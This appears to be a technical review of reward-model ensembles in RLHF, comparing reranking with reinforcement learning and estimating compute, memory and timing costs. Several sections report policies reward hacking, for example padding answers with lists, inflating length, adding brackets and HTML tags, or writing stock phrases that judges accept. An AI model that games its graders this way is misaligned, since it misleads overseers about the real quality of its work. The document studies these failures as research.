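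The growth under the mean suggests that the policy was finding responses that some members overrated and others didn't. The penalty largely stopped this. But the penalized policy is trained partly to produce low variance, so low variance isn't independent evidence that its responses are good. Over thousands of updates, training also pushes the policy toward errors that all five members share, because the penalty discourages the others. In Coste and colleagues' runs without a KL term, the penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, even though the members' disagreement had barely grown.

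An operator can also log disagreement as a warning sign without penalizing it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues did this in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) while training a Qwen3-14B policy on the mean of three smaller reward models. They report that disagreement rose along with reward hacking across three starting policies. The evidence is weak because their measure of hacking divides each reward by its starting value, and it reached −3 million in one run, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

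### Setting the penalty weight from the KL coefficient

Tuning λ by trial and error takes repeated runs, so a formula would be useful. Hahami and colleagues propose setting λ to 1/(2β), the value from their adversarial derivation, where β is the KL coefficient.

The formula usefully adapts to the scale of the rewards. If every score doubles, β must also double to keep the same balance between reward and KL, and this halves λ. The penalty then doubles along with the scores, as it should. If λ stayed fixed, the penalty would quadruple with the variance.

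Ordinary GRPO loses this benefit because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation s, which removes their scale, but doesn't divide the KL term. A coefficient of β then has the effect that βs would have on the original scores. The matching penalty weight would be 1/(2βs), which varies from prompt to prompt, and s itself depends on the penalty. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by s.

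The formula also gives values far from those that have worked. At β = 0.01, it sets λ to 50, which is 500 times the weight in Coste and colleagues' disagreement measurements. In the invented group above, the good rollout would lose 100 points for a variance of 2. When β is this small, the exact expression, without the Gaussian approximation, nearly equals the lowest score in the ensemble. With three members, it exceeds that score by at most 0.01 · log 3, or 0.011. An operator who accepts the theory and uses a small β would do better to take the minimum than to subtract 50 times the variance.

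Hahami and colleagues also allow a looser link, in which the adversary's penalty coefficient is cβ and c sets the degree of caution. Matching Coste and colleagues' settings would require c = 500, but the theory gives no way to choose c in advance. Hahami and colleagues report no training runs that test the formula.

The formula also assumes calibration, meaning the members' variance matches the squared error of their average. Errors the members share make the variance too small, and leftover differences between their zero points can make it too large. A tuned λ can partly compensate for either problem, but a λ fixed by β can't. Estimation error also matters more. At λ = 50 and a true variance of 0.1, the typical 71% error of a five-member estimate would shift the reward by about 3.5 points.

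*RewardUQ* (2026) measured the calibration of several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model, including ensembles. The errors in their confidence bounds were below 0.01 for the two model sizes it examined closely. However, the measure only counts bounds that are too narrow to contain the observed preference rate, so extremely wide bounds would get a perfect score. A low error therefore doesn't show that the variances are the right size, which Hahami and colleagues' formula requires. *RewardUQ* also used a fixed benchmark and did not test reinforcement learning, where the policy moves toward responses that are hardest for the ensemble members to judge.

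### Ensemble penalties in GRPO and with model judges

Much of the recent work on penalizing uncertain rewards avoids ensembles. Pan and colleagues say ensembles require a prohibitive amount of computation, and estimate uncertainty from one reward model instead. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also estimates uncertainty from one model. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of image and video generation, describes GARDO, a method that penalizes rewards in regions where the reward model is uncertain.

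Ono and colleagues ran an ensemble penalty inside Dr.GRPO as a baseline for their own method. They subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation among three members' scores from the reward, and compared this with ordinary Dr.GRPO using one larger reward model. The figures are win rates against reference responses at the end of training.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | One reward model | Three with a penalty |
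|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The penalty did worse on every summarization task and better on both instruction tasks. On the instruction tasks, the policies ended about where they had started, so the penalty prevented a decline but didn't produce a clear improvement. The smaller size of the ensemble members doesn't explain the worst result, since three members of the same size as the single reward model gave 5.9% instead of 6.1%. A disagreement penalty evidently doesn't always prevent a run from going wrong. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, but the two smaller summarization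 policies had three runs each.

Banerjee and colleagues use a version of PPO that keeps the mean reward unchanged and multiplies the KL term for each response by the members' variance, so that the objective is the sum of R − σ² · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Subtracting a penalty from the reward makes responses with high disagreement less likely, whereas scaling the KL term discourages large changes in their probability in either direction. This requires more control than a custom reward function usually provides, because the calculation needs the response's probability under both policies.

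Of eighty GPT-2 policies trained with ordinary PPO, 29% ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% of eighty trained with a ten-member ensemble. Average reward did not differ significantly between the two groups. The ensemble made results more consistent, which matters to an operator who can afford only one training run.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried the method with prompted model judges, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge returned a range of plausible scores instead of a single number, and a wider range meant a higher variance. With a Mistral-7B policy and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the share of policies worse than the starting policy fell from 36% to 7%. However, the experiment defined true quality as the midpoint of the same judge's range. It therefore shows that the method handles random noise around that midpoint, but it can't show whether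 the policy exploited errors in the midpoint itself.

Policies exploit such mistakes. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small Qwen judge graded answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5. Although the judge was given the correct answer, the policy learned to raise its grades by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, and its accuracy on test problems peaked early. A KL term prevented the worst of this. Several judges built on the same model might well share the weakness, and then their disagreement would not expose it.

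*AgentTune* varies the judge with less compute by drawing the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed wording. Each call returns only one score, so this doesn't measure disagreement. If the judge scores the rollouts in a GRPO group separately, some of the differences between their scores will come from the prompt wording instead of the rollouts' quality. The software can avoid that by sending the whole group in one call and asking the judge for a strict ranking.

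## What each mode achieved in experiments

Two studies from 2023 each used the same ensembles for reranking and reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues took their preference labels from a gold reward model and concluded that ensembles can prevent overoptimization in both modes. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found that ensembles helped in both modes but did not eliminate several kinds of reward hacking. Later experiments, some with larger policies and more varied ensemble members, mostly support Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion for reinforcement learning.

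### Members from one pretrained model, with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models, as the policy. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers, then used it to generate two answers to each of 46,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the better answer in each pair. The team also made a noisy version of the data by flipping 25% of the labels at random.

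Each ensemble had five members of equal size, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same pairs, including the same flipped labels. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

In reranking with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy (the paper's abstract gives the gain as up to 70%). Using the minimum of the members' scores, or penalizing their variance, showed no overoptimization. Using the mean led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but the final gold score was still well above that of the single models.

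Percentage gains in a reward score depend on where the scale puts zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. These figures are for the variance penalty with noisy labels. They give the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the ensemble's answer to a single reward model's:

| Size of each member | Reranking | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
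| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain thus corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. The choice of aggregation rule mattered more in training than in reranking. Replacing the variance penalty with the mean lowered performance by at most 3.6 percentage points in reranking, but in PPO it lowered performance by 8.2 points with the smallest ensemble members and 6.9 with the largest.

The reranking result is also a fairly easy test, because with clean labels there was little overoptimization for the ensemble to prevent. Coste and colleagues say that overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-n without label noise, because generating enough samples would have taken too much compute.

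Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a KL penalty, one-twentieth the size of the one a single reward model needed. The protection lasted when training was extended from 3,000 steps to 10,000, and the ensembles kept their advantage with 35% of the labels flipped.

Picking the most accurate single model would not have given a developer the same protection as an ensemble. Among the 44-million-parameter models used in reranking, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

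The gold score is a preference model's rating of the answers, and the experiments don't test whether the answers became more accurate. In one of the paper's samples, the policies were asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on one reward model repeated itself at length about a "major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 13 miles south of downtown.

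### Separately pretrained members, with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether ensemble members need to differ in their pretraining as well as their fine-tuning. They used T5, an older family of Google language models, at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times. This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members were pretrained separately. In the other, they shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, like the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles.

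Two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and replying helpfully in a dialogue, used preferences from human annotators. A third task was summarizing news articles, with a reward for being consistent with the article. A larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same data as the ensemble members, scored the results.

Separate pretraining helps because models that share pretraining also share many errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average sample. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. The models with the same pretraining therefore detected less than half as much of the overestimate as the others did.

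Each reranking win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. The mean rule selected that response from 64 samples for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and size of each member | One reward model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
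| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

An ensemble beat a single model the size of one of its members in every row, but a larger single model can do about as well. On TL;DR, five separately pretrained members with 770 million parameters each won 85.0% of the time, about the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model, although the ensemble had 28% more parameters in total. Five members with shared pretraining won only 81.4% of the time. On dialogue, the separately pretrained ensemble did slightly better than the larger model.

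Most operators also can't pretrain separate models, and instead start from one that someone else pretrained. Eisenstein and colleagues released all fifteen of their pretrained T5 models, but T5 is now a weak base for a reward model.

The evaluator learned from the same preferences as the ensemble members and might share their errors, so the team also used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen this preference data. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models on both tasks, but separate pretraining had a statistically significant advantage only on TL;DR. The aggregation rule made little difference in these experiments, and the mean usually performed best or close to it.

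In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL coefficients. These are the evaluator's average scores on TL;DR for members of 770 million parameters, again with the mean rule:

| KL coefficient | One reward model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
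| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

When the coefficient dropped from 0.03 to 0.01, the score fell for a single reward model and for an ensemble with shared pretraining, which is a sign of overoptimization, but kept rising for an ensemble with separately pretrained members. When those members had 220 million parameters, however, the separately pretrained ensemble's score also fell over the same range, from −0.34 to −0.82.

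Reinforcement learning achieved much higher scores than reranking. With an ensemble of five separately pretrained 3-billion-parameter reward models, the best of 64 summaries scored 0.83 on average, while summaries from the trained policy scored 2.37. Even a policy trained on one reward model of that size scored 1.73. However, these scores came from an evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the trained policies moved further from their starting point.

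### Reward hacking that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policy's text, using an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models with 770 million parameters each. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers were formatted as lists, and annotators preferred them about as often as they rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its members when each was used alone.

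Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but training increased both far beyond anything in the preference data. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer specific claims that could contradict the article.

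The members agreed about these changes, so an uncertainty penalty had no disagreement to act on. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A trained policy can produce responses for which every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

The experiments tracked these features only in reinforcement learning, but reranking doesn't necessarily avoid them. Rare errors are unlikely to appear in a small number of samples, but lists are not rare. If 8% of a policy's answers are lists and the ensemble always scores lists highest, reranking 16 samples will return a list 74% of the time. Reranking does limit how extreme the chosen response can be, since it can't return a summary longer than the longest one sampled.

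Building an ensemble's members on different base models removes only some of their shared errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two open model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama models initially favour words about agency, while the Gemma models favour words about communion, or closeness to others. More preference data narrows this gap, but for some reward models it remains large after more than 630,000 preferences. An ensemble with both families could benefit from the difference.

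*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studied a different bias, in which a short prefix shifts a reward model's preferences, and found much less lasting variety between models. The base models' biases differed at first but became similar after training on the same preference data. Errors that come from the data will therefore tend to appear in every ensemble member, whichever base model it started from.

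### Why the two studies disagree about reinforcement learning

The source of the labels probably explains much of the disagreement. In the synthetic setup, the gold model both supplies the labels and judges the result. If it overrates long answers, the ensemble members learn to overrate them too, the policy produces them, and the gold model scores this as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues could detect such changes because they measured features of the text and used a second evaluator.

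The added noise also differs from human error. Flipping labels at random makes the data less informative but doesn't consistently favour one kind of answer, whereas human annotators may, for example, lean slightly toward longer summaries. Every ensemble member can learn that tendency from the data.

The two teams also measured the trade-off between reward and KL divergence differently. Coste and colleagues tracked both quantities during a run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps and evaluated the final version. A policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its current divergence, so it may not have exploited errors that it would find with longer training. The 10,000-step runs by Coste and colleagues partly address this concern, but only for ensembles of 44-million-parameter members and policies trained with a KL penalty.

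Coste and colleagues reported the better results even though their ensembles were less diverse, since all the members came from one pretrained model. Diversity among the members therefore can't explain the disagreement.

Ensembles can also fail when the labels are synthetic. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested four-member ensembles on Alpaca-7B, a policy five times the size of the Pythia model. The members had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and a gold model based on Llama3-8B labelled their data. Policies trained with PPO still overoptimized, whether the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty. The paper treats the KL penalty as a separate method, so these ensembles apparently ran without one. If so, the result matches Coste and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL term and doesn't test the combination they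 recommend, an ensemble with a KL penalty.

The same paper offers evidence for the extrapolation account. It split the policy's responses into those with only tokens that were plausible given the preference data and those with at least one implausible token. A single reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving the first group and 58.1% of those involving the second. The second group grew as training continued.

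### More varied judges in reinforcement learning

If shared pretraining were the main problem, judges from different companies should do much better. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried this with a policy based on Qwen3-4B and school mathematics problems. They asked the policy itself and three fixed language models from different families whether each solution was correct, then averaged the four log probabilities of "Yes". This average is fairly cautious, because a single judge that gives "Yes" a probability close to zero lowers the reward sharply.

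With four judges, the reward was smoother than with one, but training ended in the same collapse. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The policy trained with one judge had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the policy trained with four also found stock reasoning that most of the judges accepted. The training loss had no KL term, so the experiment can't show whether a small KL term would have prevented the collapse.

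Adding a few known answers worked better than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts gave a single judge the correct answer for 1% of the prompts, the collapse largely disappeared and accuracy declined only slightly. For tasks with checkable answers, this takes much less compute than running three more models on every rollout.

Judges can also share the error of rejecting good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while declining scored 0.5. The models didn't learn to decline when the judges were lenient, so the researchers made the judges stricter. In the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the answers given before training.

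At that setting, judges from four different labs tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Among the 750 training questions, the policy correctly named only twelve such capitals. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them. The two policies trained on that vote then declined to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, no better than the typical result with a single judge. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't have helped, because it lowers the reward for answers that some judges doubt, and the judges were wrong to doubt these.

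This experiment also shows that the same error can do wider harm in training than in reranking. A judge used for reranking harms only the answers it scores badly, but the trained policy generalized from the rejections to the whole category. The Llama-based policies declined 62 to 95% of the former capitals that their own judge would have accepted.

The judges' knowledge carried over much less. Even training on rewards from an answer key corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions. Reranking can still use the judge on each new question, while a trained policy has to rely on what it learned. Knowing one capital doesn't help a model recall another, so the difference may be smaller on tasks that reward a general skill.

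Ensembles of conventional reward models have not been reliable in recent reinforcement learning experiments either, as Ono and colleagues' mixed results showed.

### Later evidence on reranking

The newer evidence on reranking is more favourable, but the gains are small. Afrin and Shihab used five existing reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The policy that wrote the answers had only 360 million parameters and rarely solved a problem. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the single reward model that had performed best on separate data. That difference could easily be due to chance. The ensemble beat the average of the five single models by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

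No other aggregation rule, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, clearly beat the mean. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer for about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble missed most of the available improvement. Shared errors are a likely reason. In a separate test by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four reward models reduced the error variance only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

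*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that averaging can do much better under ideal conditions. Its bound on the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√k for k members, so quadrupling the number of members halves the bound. The proof assumes that the members' errors would average out to zero over many training runs. A shared preference for lists violates that assumption, and adding members trained in the same way would not remove the preference.

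### Comparisons at equal compute and at frontier scale

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared the two modes directly, using one reward model instead of an ensemble. They calculated the highest average reward that any policy could achieve at a given KL divergence, for a summarization task with Pythia-1B and a safety task with Zephyr-7B. Best-of-n came close to this limit for every n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings.

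Reranking gains more reward per nat in this comparison, but operators pay for compute. Best-of-n needs extra samples for every prompt, while training compute can be spread over all later use. The comparison also measures the reward being optimized, so it can't show which mode gives better answers when the reward model is wrong.

Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues compared the modes at equal compute. In both studies, training the policies with reinforcement learning took far more compute than drawing a few dozen samples for a prompt, and neither group estimated how many prompts it would take for sampling to use as much compute as training. Eisenstein and colleagues got higher scores from training, but this doesn't show that training was the better use of a fixed amount of compute.

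Their results also come from policies far smaller than today's leading models. Coste and colleagues called for replication with larger language models, which later experiments have only partly provided. Sahoo and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter policy but no disagreement penalty. *RewardUQ* tested uncertainty estimates for reward models built on language models of up to 32 billion parameters, but tested full adapter ensembles only up to 4 billion. No method was consistently best, and the gains from size diminished, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. If frontier-scale ensembles are also more overconfident, their members may disagree too little for a penalty to catch their mistakes.

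## The cost of running several reward models on every rollout

A reward model ensemble increases only some of the resources that reinforcement learning needs. The policy still generates each rollout once, and the trainer updates on it in the same way, however many members score it. The extra members require compute for training and scoring, GPU memory to hold them, and time to wait for their scores. A developer can train a member once and reuse it in later runs, but must run it on every rollout. Memory can run out while the processors are mostly idle, and the waiting time depends on how the operator arranges the hardware.

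### Training the members

Developers build most ensembles by fine-tuning k copies of one pretrained language model on preference data. Coste and colleagues trained each member for five passes over 46,000 prompts, each with two answers. The prompts had at most 520 tokens and the answers at most 256, so each member processed at most about 360 million tokens.

If the base model had been pretrained on 300 billion tokens, pretraining an ensemble member from scratch would take over 800 times as much compute as fine-tuning it, since training takes about six operations per parameter per token in both phases. Five separately pretrained members would process 1.5 trillion tokens in total, compared with 1.8 billion for five members fine-tuned from one downloaded base.

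Few developers can therefore copy the separately pretrained ensembles that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Coste and colleagues argue for ensembles over a single larger reward model because the larger model would need a larger pretrained base, and pretraining is expensive. That argument is weaker when a suitable open model is available to download. Fine-tuning ensemble members from different open model families also avoids pretraining, and costs no more than fine-tuning them all from one base of the same size.

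Fine-tuning a member on 360 million tokens takes about as much compute as having it score 1,000 iterations of 1,024 rollouts, each 1,000 tokens long. The developer can reuse the fine-tuned members in all the runs needed to tune the uncertainty penalty and the KL coefficient. Retraining the members during a run, as Ono and colleagues did with a single reward model, takes additional compute each time, and the amount grows with k.

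### Holding the members in memory

Reward models don't change while the policy trains, so they take up much less memory than a model the trainer is updating. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB and five need 70 GB. A model in training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the trainer also stores a gradient, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for the optimizer. A 7-billion-parameter critic for PPO therefore needs about 112 GB, so a developer who moves from PPO to GRPO, which doesn't use a critic, frees enough memory for all five reward models.

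The difference grows once the models process text. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a frozen model can reuse the same working memory for each layer, whereas a model in training has to keep intermediate results from every layer for the backward pass. They also note that operators can store frozen models at lower precision, move them to host memory or serve them from other machines. Ensemble members can also share most of their weights, though this may make their errors more alike.

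Memory becomes a problem mainly when ensemble members share GPUs with the policy while it generates responses. The policy stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache. In the standard design that Besta and colleagues analyse, each token adds two numbers per layer for every unit of the model's width. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that is about half a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision, so a 14 GB member takes the space of about 27,000 cached tokens. Many newer models have smaller caches, so the same space would hold more tokens. When the cache runs out of room, the serving software has to interrupt some responses and resume them later, which slows generation for the whole batch.

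### Operations per rollout

Compute per rollout is in the same units as for reranking. A policy with N parameters needs about 2NT operations to write a response of T tokens. The frozen starting policy needs another 2NT to read the response and supply the KL term. The update takes about 6NT, with 2NT for the forward pass and about twice that for the backward pass. Each ensemble member the size of the policy reads the response once, which takes 2NT.

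PPO's critic adds a forward pass to predict the reward and 6NT for its update. The table's figures are for a critic as large as the policy. Some trainers also update several times on the same rollouts. Coste and colleagues made four passes over each batch, which quadruples the compute for updates but adds none for scoring, because the trainer can reuse the scores.

| Operations per rollout, in units of NT | No critic, one update | Critic, one update | No critic, four updates | Critic, four updates |
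|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reference pass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critic's prediction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy update | 6 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Critic update | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| **Total with one member** | 12 | 20 | 30 | 56 |
| **Total with five members** | 20 | 28 | 38 | 64 |
| Rise from one member to five | 67% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Same rise, members a tenth of the size | 8% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

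Four extra full-size members always add 8NT of compute. This is a smaller share of the total in PPO only because the rest of the run takes more compute. A run with five members and no critic takes 20NT per rollout, the same as a run with one member and a critic.

A run with no KL term can skip the reference pass, and five members then raise the total from 10NT to 18NT, or by 80%. Prompts change the ratio less than might be expected. The policy can process a prompt once for a whole group of rollouts, but the reference model, the update and the members may each have to process it again with every response. Even for very long prompts, the rise in the first column stays below 80%.

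At a fixed compute budget, going from one full-size member to five in GRPO leaves enough compute for only 60% as many rollouts. The larger ensemble may still be worthwhile, since more training against a single flawed reward model can make the policy worse. Using smaller members avoids most of the reduction in rollouts. In Coste and colleagues' main experiments, the members were so small that four extra ones added less than 1% to the operations per rollout. But small members may be less accurate on the trained policy's responses, as Ono and colleagues found when they compared single reward models of two sizes.

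Larger members can also require a longer run. Coste and colleagues trained their policies for 6,000 PPO steps instead of 3,000 when the members had 1.3 billion parameters, because policies improved more slowly with larger reward models. Doubling the number of steps doubles the compute for generation, scoring and updates, so it can add more compute than the four extra members do.

When the policy is a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used for each token. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, according to *CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that generate teaching materials. A conventional reward model with 7 billion parameters is less than 1% of GLM-5's total size, but it needs about 17% as many operations to read a token. Without a critic, expanding the ensemble from one such reward model to five would raise the operations per rollout by about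 14%.

### Why hours don't follow operations

Generation takes a much larger share of the time than of the operations, because the policy writes its tokens one at a time. In the table above, generation is only 2 of the 20 units in a PPO run with one member and one update. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a critic. Its experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight L40S GPUs, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens.

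If the other 18 units take the remaining 31.6% of the time, four extra full-size members, which add 8 units in total, would lengthen the run by about 14%, even though they increase the operation count by 40%. This rough estimate assumes that scoring runs as efficiently as the rest of the non-generation work and that no steps overlap.

Scoring time also depends on how the models are placed on hardware. If the reference model and all the members run at the same time on separate GPUs, scoring takes as long as the slowest model. If they take turns on the same GPUs, their times add up. For example, if each model takes five seconds to read a batch, a reference model and five members take five seconds in parallel and 30 seconds in sequence. The operations are the same in both cases, but running in parallel requires more GPUs.

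Even when ensemble members run in parallel, a slow one can hold up the others. GRPO needs scores for a whole group before it can compute any advantages, and taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement requires a score from every member. If 1% of scoring calls are unusually slow, a group of eight rollouts has an 8% chance of including a slow call with one member, and a 33% chance with five members, which make 40 calls. An operator could drop late scores, but this would change the minimum and the estimated disagreement for those rollouts.

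Measured scoring times are mostly modest. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on 32 H800 GPUs. Each step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt and up to 16,000 tokens per response. Rule-based checks scored the mathematics, a sandbox ran the code, and a 7-billion-parameter language model judged the third task.

| Task | Generation | Scoring | Training |
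|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Language model as judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

If five such judges ran one after another, and each one after the first added 7% of the original step time, the step would take 28% longer. This is close to a worst case because it assumes no overlap between scoring and generation.

In another code experiment, scoring grew to nearly 22% of training time after the team shortened generation by moving prompts with very long answers into separate steps. The increase came from the sandbox, where about 5% of the prompts hit a 30-second limit on running the code. This sandbox time is a poor guide to how much compute a reward model needs, and an ensemble wouldn't multiply it. However, the experiment shows that scoring takes a larger share of each step when generation gets faster.

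### What one more member costs on a real cluster

Operators often reserve GPUs for a reward model so that it doesn't compete with the policy. Those GPUs are idle most of the time. In *ROLLART*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on software engineering tasks with 32 H800 GPUs, using 28 for generation and four for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The four reward GPUs averaged 7.4% utilization, so together they did the work of about 0.3 of one fully used GPU.

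The same four extra members could therefore have very different prices on this cluster, depending on where they run:

| Placement of four extra members | Extra GPU capacity | Effect on scoring time |
|---|---|---|
| On the four reserved GPUs | None, with average utilization rising to about 37% | Up to five times as long |
| On four new GPUs per member | 16 GPUs, or 50% more than before | Little change |
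| On a service that charges for use | About 1.2 GPUs' worth of work | Little change, apart from network delay |

These estimates rely on average utilization, which hides bursts of scoring when many rollouts finish together. A GPU can also register as busy while working well below full speed. But the four reserved GPUs have 320 GB of memory in total, and five members need only 70 GB. On this cluster, an operator who has already reserved GPUs for one member could probably add four more members without buying hardware.

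Other clusters have less spare capacity. In the *RollPacker* experiments, a GPU reserved for the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged about 22.6% utilization. Four such judges would use roughly 90% of the GPU's capacity on average, and a fifth would exceed it. An extra ensemble member can add almost no cost until the reserved GPUs are full, and then the next one requires another GPU.

#### Scoring during generation

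The trainer can start scoring before the whole batch is finished. In the *RollPacker* measurements, three-quarters of the responses were no longer than about 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, but the longest reached 16,000. The ensemble members can score the short responses while the policy is still generating the long ones. Only the scores for the last few responses then delay the update, so running five members in sequence adds much less time than in the worst case. The trainer can centre the scores within a group only after that group's last response is scored, but the calculation takes almost no time.

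Overlap works best when some responses are much longer than others. If all the responses finish together, the reward models are mostly idle until the whole batch arrives at once. Besta and colleagues point out that overlap also uses more memory, because unfinished responses keep their caches while the reward models run.

Gao and colleagues' *RollPacker* runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. Neither model kept the GPUs fully busy, so the two could run together. To leave room for the policy's cache, the system keeps most of the judge's layers in host memory and copies them to the GPU as needed. An ensemble could use the same method, but each member's weights would have to be copied separately, and five members might saturate the host-to-GPU connection that one judge leaves mostly free.

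The team's full set of scoring changes also included shorter sandbox limits. For a 7-billion-parameter policy with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, these changes raised the speedup over an ordinary trainer from 1.30 to 2.01 times. For a 32-billion-parameter policy with responses of up to 32,000 tokens, the speedup rose only from 2.21 to 2.48 times, because scoring was a smaller part of the longer runs. The tests mixed mathematics, code and judged tasks, and they don't show how much of the gain came from the judge.

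#### Paying only for scores

A reward model's weights stay fixed during training, so any machine with a copy can score any rollout. The model therefore suits serverless computing, where a platform assigns GPUs when requests arrive and takes them back afterwards. In a separate *ROLLART* test, Gao and colleagues ran three mathematics training jobs on 16 H800s with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. One arrangement used eight GPUs for training, four for generation and four for scoring. The other sent scoring to a serverless platform and used the four freed GPUs for generation.

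Average generation time per step, including scoring, fell from 158 seconds to 77. Most of that gain probably came from doubling the number of GPUs that generate responses, and the timing doesn't account for the platform's own GPUs. Utilization of the GPUs used for scoring rose from 6% to 88%. Sending a rollout to the platform added 0.01 seconds on average and at most 2.1 seconds.

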